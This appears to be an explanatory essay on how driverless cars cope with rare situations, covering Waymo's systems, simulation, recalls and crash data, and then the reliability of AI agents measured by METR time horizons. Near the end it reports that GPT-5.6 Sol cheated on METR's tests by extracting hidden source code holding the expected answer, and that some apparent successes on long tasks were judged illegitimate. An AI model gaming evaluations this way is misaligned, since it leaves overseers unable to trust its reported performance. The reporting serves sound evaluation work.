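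Liu and Feng also see better generalisation and reasoning as one possible solution, since people learn to drive with so little practice. If Patel is right, cars built on such models should handle a larger share of new situations the first time they encounter them, without having driven many more miles.

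## How do driverless cars handle situations they were not trained on?

Patel suggested that a model with general knowledge might respond correctly when someone waves a car down. Waymo already uses such a model in its robotaxis. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the model fits into the wider system and gives the example of a police officer using hand signals at a collision.

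### A police officer at a collision

Suppose two cars have crashed at a junction. The traffic light is red, but an officer is waving drivers past the wreck and into the oncoming lane.

A Waymo car has three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it captures the shape and position of the wreck and the officer. Cameras pick up colours and signs, while radar tracks speed and works in fog, dust and heavy rain. The car also has a detailed map of the usual lanes and signals, which frees computing power for whatever has changed.

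Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that process the scene. The faster one merges the sensor data, identifies objects, and determines how they are moving. The slower one is a vision-language model, which can interpret images and describe them in words. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, so it can draw on knowledge from outside driving data.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The road past it may be clear, so the positions of the objects alone would not keep the car away. The vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. At the junction, the model would have to recognise the officer and work out which drivers the officer was signalling to.

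The vision-language model only supplies what Waymo calls "hints", because the company finds such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. A third network combines these hints with the fast network's output, predicts what other road users will do, and proposes a path. The versions in the car are fairly small "student" models, which Waymo trains to reproduce the behavior of larger "teacher" models, a technique called distillation.

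A separate safety system checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The officer is directing the car through a red light and into the oncoming lane, so a system that applied the ordinary rules strictly would stop the car from obeying. Waymo's post doesn't explain how the check handles lawful exceptions.

If the car still can't interpret the scene reliably, it can contact Waymo's remote staff, who can look through its cameras, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path. The car keeps doing the driving. This means it can handle scenes it can't interpret on its own, as long as it detects the problem and waits somewhere safe.

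Remote staff can't help with a mistake the car makes confidently, or with a danger that leaves only a second to react. They could also be overwhelmed if many cars needed them at once, as might happen in the power cut Koopman describes. Waymo's ten lessons don't mention remote staff, so they don't show how many unfamiliar scenes the cars handle alone.

### Tesla's cameras and single network

Tesla's cars use cameras without lidar, and an end-to-end network turns the video into steering and speed. The network has to learn what a police officer's gestures mean from recordings of people driving, because nobody writes rules for them. Tesla can collect these recordings from a very large number of customers' cars.

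In its post, Waymo argues against this kind of design without naming Tesla. It says that driverless cars need more than cameras to operate safely at scale, and that people can't easily tell how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. It also uses the term "false summit" for improving a driver-assistance system in the hope that it will eventually need no driver.

Waymo is a competitor, and its 200 million driverless miles are evidence that its own design works, but they don't show that a camera-only design can't work. Its case for a separate safety check is stronger, because such a check can block a dangerous path even if nobody knows why the network generated it.

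The two designs are also more alike than this argument suggests. Waymo also trains its networks end to end, so an error in the final path can lead to adjustments as far back as the stage that processes sensor data. The difference is that Waymo's system produces an explicit list of objects and road features as well, which the safety check can use.

### Making rare cases on purpose

Waymo can also use simulation to prepare for a scene before any of its cars encounters it. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, but the other traffic doesn't react to what the car does. If the car brakes for an officer, the vehicle behind carries on as recorded, even if it hits the car. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react, so the driving system can try different actions and learn from the consequences through reinforcement learning.

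In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model to generate driving scenes that its cars have never encountered. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos and can create interactive 3D worlds. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

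Engineers can change what the car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. In the junction case, they could move the officer, add rain, or have another driver ignore the signals. Nvidia offers other developers a similar generator, OmniDreams, announced in June (Nvidia, 2026).

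Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and its simulations run to tens of billions of miles, so people can't review all of the driving. Waymo built an automatic critic that checks for unsafe or illegal driving and for lesser faults such as harsh braking. The critic is used in reinforcement learning much as an answer checker is used in maths, though good driving is much harder to define than a correct answer.

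Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But the driving system, the simulator and the critic are all based on the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a gesture, the simulated traffic might respond to it wrongly and the critic might still rate the driving as good. Waymo doesn't report how often all three make the same mistake.

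A generated scene can also look realistic even if the people in it don't behave realistically. Waymo itself writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver.

### Do driving models follow scaling laws?

If larger models trained on more driving make fewer mistakes, a developer could reduce failures without identifying each rare case. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers. Each model took five seconds of a scene as input and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

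The loss fell with training computation *C* roughly as it does for language models. The best fit was

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where *b* is negative and L∞ is a floor. The floor may come from real unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it mostly reflects limits of their study, such as overlapping training examples.

They also calculated how best to spend extra computation. With ten times as much computation, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and use about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it trained on far more data for its size. This may be because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

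Some of the training data can come from other people's driving. When models learned only from the road users around Waymo's cars, ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff.

Earlier studies had found that better predictions often did not come with better driving, so Baniodeh and colleagues also had the models drive in 30-second simulations, chosen to be varied and interesting. A model failed if it caused a collision or drove a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training computation grew. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction, although the study covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of computation.

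It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The models received no images, only road layouts, traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and sizes of road users. The officer would have appeared in this data as a pedestrian-sized box standing in the road. Making the models larger couldn't have helped them interpret a gesture that was missing from their input.

### Driving models that reason in words

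Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a reason before they choose a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first of these models, describes the process. The model takes in recent camera images and writes, for example, that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network uses the images and this explanation to plan the car's path for the next six seconds. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second.

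Nvidia compared this model with one that had trained on the same clips without explanations. Each model proposed six paths for each of a set of difficult scenes, and Nvidia measured how far the best of the six was from the path the human driver took. Reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

Across 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11%, down from 17%, and had a close encounter in 3%, down from 4%. The second drop amounts to about one fewer close encounter. The other traffic followed its recorded paths and couldn't react to the car.

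The reasoning model had learned from explanations and also wrote its own, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *nuReasoning*. They collected 20,000 clips of rare or difficult driving from the driverless-car company Motional and added labels that described the scene, explained the driver's decision and assessed the alternatives. A model trained on the clips without these labels scored 64.98 out of 100 on new scenes. The same model trained with the labels scored 73.09, even though it wrote no explanations while driving.

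Writing out the reasoning did not improve scores further. Of two models trained on the decision labels, one wrote out its reasoning before planning a path and scored 70.23, while the other planned the path directly and scored 70.91. The first took 1.7 seconds per scene, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 23 metres. The second took 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels less than 3 metres.

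If this result holds more widely, a small model in a car could benefit from reasoning that a large model did beforehand. Nvidia's newest 32-billion-parameter model is meant partly for this. According to *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development*, it can write reasoning labels to train other models, and developers can distil it into smaller models that run in the vehicle.

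Training on rare scenes may matter even more than explanations. A model that Huang and colleagues trained on a more ordinary driving dataset scored 52.63 on their test. That is 12 points lower than the model trained on their rare scenes without explanatory labels, while adding those labels raised the score by 8. The two datasets also used different sensors, so the comparison is rough.

### Scenes from outside the training data

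Huang and colleagues' test scenes came from the same cities and types of situation as their training clips. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* gives a better idea of how models handle unfamiliar situations, because it tested existing models on a new collection of rare scenes without training them on it first. A path scores up to 10 if it resembles an expert's, up to 7 if it is right except for the speed, up to 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the route instruction, and zero if it leads to a crash.

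| Model | Type | Score | Score without its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving, no reasoning | 2.74 | |
| UniAD | Driving, no reasoning | 3.29 | |
| DMAD | Driving, no reasoning | 3.52 | |
| AutoVLA | Driving, reasoning | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | Driving, reasoning | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving, reasoning | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, reasoning | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | |
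| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | |

All three general-purpose models did better than the driving models that don't reason, despite having no special training in driving, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was only slightly ahead. This supports Patel's view that broad knowledge carries over to driving. Karpathy's caution also looks justified, since even the best model was only about halfway to a perfect score.

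Most of the reasoning models did better than the others, but removing their reasoning made almost no difference. So their advantage probably comes from what they learned in training, or their size, rather than from the reasoning they write as they drive.

This is unlike ARC-AGI, where reasoning at test time raised scores greatly. One explanation is that a puzzle comes with solved examples on which a model can test its guesses. A driving model has no such check and has to act almost at once.

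The models also often don't do what they have just written. Depending on the model, the stated and planned actions differed in 50% to 97% of the rare scenes. For eight of ten models, a simple program that carried out the stated actions scored better than the path the model had planned. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose planned paths were better. The other eight seem to have some useful knowledge that they don't use when planning a path, so linking their plans more closely to their stated actions might bring a quick improvement.

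Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects its path by rewriting the reasoning before the model planned the path. The reasoning had some influence, but the camera images had much more. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation, for example from moving left to moving right, shifted the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking out the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres.

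Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction in each model's description with the side where its path ended. The two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, slightly less often than chance would predict, and in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset for AutoVLA. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose descriptions often refer to small movements within a lane. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it started.

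Training can strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its actions. When Nvidia rewarded an early Alpamayo model only for good explanations, the explanations improved, but their agreement with the model's actions fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Nvidia also rewarded agreement, the score rose to 0.85 and the model's planned paths became more accurate.

### Adapting on the spot or retraining the fleet

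If a robotaxi gets past the officer safely, a passenger can't tell whether it adapted on the spot, had been trained on similar scenes or got help from remote staff. The difference matters because retraining reduces the number of situations that are new to the car, while an ability to adapt means it can handle a new situation the first time.

Waymo has described how it retrains its driving system. Suppose one of its cars stops at the junction and ignores the officer. The critic flags the event, and Waymo generates examples of better behaviour and trains the system on them. Waymo then tests the new version in simulation, where the critic checks that the problem is fixed, and releases it once it passes the company's safety review.

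Every car in the fleet then benefits from one car's mistake, which doesn't happen with human drivers. But the correction comes too late to help the first car. In its accounts, Waymo doesn't say how long the process takes or how often a corrected failure returns.

There is much less public evidence of cars adapting on the spot. Waymo gives the officer and the burning vehicle as examples of what its vision-language model is for, but doesn't report how often the model's hints change a car's path or how often they are right. Its accounts also don't describe a car updating its parameters on the road, or retaining what it inferred at one junction for use at the next.

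The tests on rare scenes come closer to measuring adaptation, but they score a few seconds of planned driving by research models that lack Waymo's maps, lidar and safety check. We can't judge from their results how well a Waymo car would do. To judge that, we would need Waymo to publish how often its cars handle an unfamiliar kind of scene correctly at the first attempt, without remote help.

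## What does the driving record show about rare situations?

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes, and it has to file recall reports with American regulators, but it doesn't publish how often its cars get through an unfamiliar scene without help. The crash figures mostly measure ordinary driving, so the recalls are more informative about rare situations.

### How much less often Waymo's cars crash

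By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts every crash of the following kinds, whoever was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
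| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is based on about 180 crashes, so its range is narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

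The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

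Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It would like to compare them with sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Newer cars with modern safety features are a somewhat tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for the latest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than for all cars.

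In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo later reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million.

The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in each of the last three updates. Each figure covers all miles driven to date, so a brief rise in the crash rate might not change it. But the most recent 100 million miles make up more than a third of the total, so the reduction over those miles must also have been about 82% for the overall figure to stay the same.

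The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a range of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

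This is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't depend on how the company classifies crashes, though Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and there were too few miles in Austin to estimate it.

About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. The empty cars probably lower the injury figures a little, but they can't explain most of the difference, because the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much.

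Tesla's driverless service has no comparable figure. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires it. Chinese operators such as Pony AI do most of their driving where American crash-reporting rules don't apply, so researchers can't use the same method for them.

### Setting off too soon

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

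*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the problem to an August change in how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved on.

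The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 cars. The cars had received 12 citations but had not hit anyone. The last citation was on 14 November, before the update had reached the whole fleet, so the recall report doesn't show whether the fix worked.

School buses are rare per mile driven, but they are foreseeable. A software update meant as an improvement introduced the fault, so updates can also remove abilities.

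A similar-looking fault led to another recall a year later, in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they didn't reliably stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model was meant to handle. The company had a software fix before it filed the recall, but it's too soon to tell whether the fault will return. Waymo hasn't said how many signals the cars obeyed, so the recall doesn't show that they usually misread officers.

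### Floods, a power cut and emergency scenes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In one of the other flooding incidents, a passenger escaped through a window, according to Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026).

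Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent fix. If no car has driven into a flood since then, that would show the restriction works, but not that the cars have learned how to handle flooded roads.

Waymo had anticipated this danger, since a flooded street was one of its examples of a simulated scene. The car also detected the water. The failure was in the decision to continue, which a longer list of rare situations or better sensors would not necessarily have prevented.

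In December 2025, San Francisco had a power cut of the kind Koopman discusses, and large numbers of Waymo's cars stopped where they were. The local news site SFist reported that, at intersections, the cars had been requesting confirmation from remote staff. Waiting for advice is sensible for one car, but it can block the streets when a whole fleet does it. Waymo will also find it hard to prove a fix on the road, because citywide power cuts are rare and running more cars in a city doesn't give it more of them to test against.

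City leaders in Austin complained that Waymo's cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials said police often had to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but the fraction doesn't measure the harm. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car delays an ambulance without hitting it.

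### The fault that kept coming back

The clearest evidence on whether fixes last comes from events involving closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers those of April and May, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026) describes those of the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
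| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Drove between cones into active roadworks in the Bay Area, seven cars | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes, eight times | Updated the software on 6 November |
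| 9 November | Entered lanes closed off with cones, three cars | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California acted |

In May, the cars had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update improved recognition, gave roadworks a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in roadworks. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, but these changes were not enough.

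The day after the November roadworks incident, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

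The October and November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they are strong evidence that seeing a failure and retraining the system doesn't always remove it, as Koopman had warned. The incidents may not share a single fault. The cars passed signs on a ramp in one case and drove between cones in another, so each layout may have been new to them. An engineer who treats closed lanes as one kind of situation will conclude that several fixes failed, while one who counts each layout separately will conclude that there are a great many rare situations. Under either count, the cars hadn't learned a general rule to stay out of closed lanes.

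### How a safer driver can make stranger mistakes

Most crashes happen in familiar situations, when someone is going too fast, looking the wrong way or reacting too late. A computer that never gets tired or distracted has a large advantage there. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes a Waymo car that stopped in time when a pedestrian ran out from behind a parked car.

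Waymo's figures by type of crash fit this explanation. At human rates, its cars would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared to an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues' results suggest that this is because quick reactions can't do much to stop a car from being hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

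Closed lanes and police roadblocks instead test whether the driver understands what other people intend, often with plenty of time to work it out. Most people understand that police driving slowly across several lanes want everyone to stay behind them, even if they have never seen this before.

A low overall crash rate can hide this weakness. In an invented example, human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, 3.9 in familiar situations and 0.1 in strange ones. A driverless car has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers in familiar situations and five times as many in strange ones. Its total is 0.39 + 0.5, or 0.89 crashes per million miles, which is 78% below the human rate.

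The car can be much safer overall and still be much worse in unusual situations. Many of its strange failures don't count toward the crash total because they end without a collision. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the car's most persistent known fault occurred.

Because the cars share their software, strange failures can also come in clusters. Seven Waymo cars entered roadworks on the same day in May, and three did so on 9 November.

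People also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo looked at how often they do before deciding on its recall. That comparison helps in judging the overall risk, but the failure is just as worrying as a sign of what the system understands, because a person who drives past a stopped bus usually knows the rule.

### Are new kinds of failure becoming rarer?

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept meeting new and unexpected situations as the service spread to 15 cities. We would expect a bigger fleet to have more incidents, even if each car were improving. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and 4,488 in November 2026. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months, as many as it drove in the whole period that Teoh and colleagues studied.

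Recalls give a rough estimate of how often new kinds of fault appear per mile. Waymo filed at least two in 2025, for different faults, and drove about 120 million miles that year. In 2026, it recalled cars for at least three new kinds of fault, involving floods, freeway roadworks and police signals. If it kept up its pace from the first half of the year, it had driven about 180 million miles by the time of the November recalls. Both years work out to about one new kind of fault every 60 million miles.

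This is no sign of improvement, but five faults are far too few to establish a trend. These numbers could easily have occurred even if the true rate had halved or doubled. Recalls also depend on what a company notices and how closely regulators watch.

Waymo's expansion further complicates the comparison. Its driverless cars didn't use freeways during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, so some of the 2026 faults involved a kind of road that was new to the cars. They may be encountering fewer unexpected situations on familiar streets but more in the places they have just entered.

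To settle the question, researchers would need a record of every case in which a car broke a traffic rule, blocked the road or needed rescuing, whether or not it crashed. Each record would need the date, place, type of road and software version. Researchers would also need the mileage for each month and place, which Teoh and colleagues want the government to require. Before looking at the results, they would have to decide what counts as a new kind of failure.

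With those records, researchers could follow one group of cities over time and use the Good-Turing estimate to see whether new kinds of failure made up a shrinking share of all failures. They would also need to know how often the cars handled the same situations correctly. Eight entries into closed lanes would be a much higher failure rate if the cars had passed 100 closures than if they had passed 100,000.

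American rules currently require companies to report crashes, but since June 2025 the rules have exempted more of the minor ones. Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill that would make companies report near misses too, but Maxwell writes that it failed to advance.

### Does the real world set a speed limit?

Narayanan's speed limit comes partly from having to wait for real failures to learn from. In his exchange with Cotra, he also agreed that people may be unwilling to be test subjects in the meantime.

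Cotra replied that the trouble may lie in a few missing abilities, including noticing and correcting one's own errors and learning from little data. If AI systems reached human level at both, they might become reliable without working through millions of real cases. She suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the real examples needed for a job from 10 million to 10,000.

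Narayanan accepted that the process doesn't have to be slow, though he thought it most likely would be. He also said developing a real-world ability, such as driving, mostly in a laboratory would be very convincing evidence against his view.

Waymo's experience with freeways fits his argument well. The company had tens of billions of simulated miles and more than 200 million real ones, but it discovered the problem with closed lanes only when its cars drove into them. More than six months after the first incidents, it had no lasting fix. California then took the cars off its freeways, so they could no longer learn from driving there, which is an example of the guinea-pig problem.

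The limit applies unevenly, though. In Atlanta, one of the newer cities in Waymo's safety figures, the company's cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the 8.6 million miles they had driven there by the end of June 2026. This is evidence that ordinary driving skill carries over to a new city, but not that it can be learned in a laboratory, because the cars had already driven many millions of miles elsewhere.

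The record can't refute Cotra's reply either, because Waymo's cars seem to lack the abilities she has in mind. A driver who noticed cones on both sides and workers ahead would realise the mistake and leave the lane as soon as it was safe. Waymo's engineers found the errors afterwards and spent weeks correcting them for the whole fleet. A system that could find and correct its own errors might improve much faster, though regulators would still want proof before letting it back on the freeway.

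Waymo's return to freeways could provide a fairer test. While its cars are off freeways, the company has to fix the problem mainly with simulation and old recordings. If the cars then pass thousands of closed lanes without entering one, that would be evidence against Narayanan's speed limit, because he told Cotra that truly convincing simulations would weaken his case.

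## Which abilities might AI systems still lack?

Cotra suggested to Narayanan that a few missing abilities might explain why AI systems are still unreliable in the real world. Gaining any one of them could be a tipping point, because a system might then get better at many jobs at once. Four candidates are finishing long tasks reliably, retaining what is learned on the job, learning from few examples, and inventing something new.

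### Finishing long tasks dependably

Dependability is the reliability that Narayanan and Cotra discussed: a dependable system almost never fails at the kind of work people give it.

The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains how it calculates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

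Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
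| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The list ends in April 2026 because the test is near the limit of what it can measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

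### How quickly success falls as tasks get longer

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's earlier results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its successes then decay like a radioactive material. If it completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of all twenty-hour tasks, because it has to get through ten hours twice. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

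0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A system with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success therefore has a horizon of about 3.2 hours at 80% and nine minutes at 99%. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task has many steps and failing any one of them fails the task, as in the formula for multi-step tasks. The model would also imply that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

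Newer data don't fit a constant failure rate, which would make the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Every model in the table is well below that ratio. At a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would have managed tasks of almost four hours at 80% success, but it managed 70 minutes.

Ord withdrew the model in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the chance of failing per minute falls as the task proceeds. The formula becomes

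0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

where *k* is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. The reanalysis put *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a system with a ten-hour horizon, the two versions compare as follows.

| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if *k* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
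| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

Under the new version, success rates are lower on short tasks and higher on long ones than they would be with a constant failure rate. On a forty-hour task, a system with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 20% of the time instead of 6%. A person with the same horizon would succeed 31% of the time.

A falling failure rate can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025, so it doesn't establish that agents recover from mistakes or that people do so better. The hard tasks cause failures early, and the runs that are still going are mostly on easy ones. METR's data suggest that this matters a good deal. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were mostly bad luck, nearly every task would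 have had mixed results. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 always gets right could already rely on it for those.

The 99% figures from both curves deserve little trust. METR doesn't report them because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long.

Even the 50% figures depend on modelling choices. In a March analysis, METR (2026) altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, because the fitted curve could fall more steeply. Excluding the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to about seven hours.

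Still, dependability has clearly improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote his first paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on an earlier version of the test. Just over a year later, Mythos Preview reached about three hours. The gap between the two horizons hasn't visibly improved. Developers have moved the whole curve towards longer tasks without much changing its shape.

If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon but stay far behind it. Ord calculated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, assuming a constant failure rate and a horizon that doubled every seven months. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles every 129 days. At that rate, the delay would be a little over two years, or longer if *k* is below 1.

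At a tipping point, by contrast, the 99% horizon would catch up. This could happen if systems became better at detecting their own errors. Suppose a system completes 90% of day-long tasks and correctly flags nine in ten of its failures. Unnoticed failures then make up 1% of all tasks. Once that share is low enough, an employer would check only the flagged tasks.

Current models don't seem close to that on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

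### Learning that lasts after deployment

An AI system capable of continual learning keeps improving from its own experience in use and retains what it learns without losing older skills. A new employee learns in a similar way, asking many questions in the first week and few after six months. The big commercial models normally don't do this, because their parameters stay fixed after release.

Karpathy gave the lack of continual learning as one reason he thought really capable agents were about a decade away. Amodei, in his own interview with Patel, thought the lack of it might not be a barrier, because broad training and a very long context could largely substitute for continual learning.

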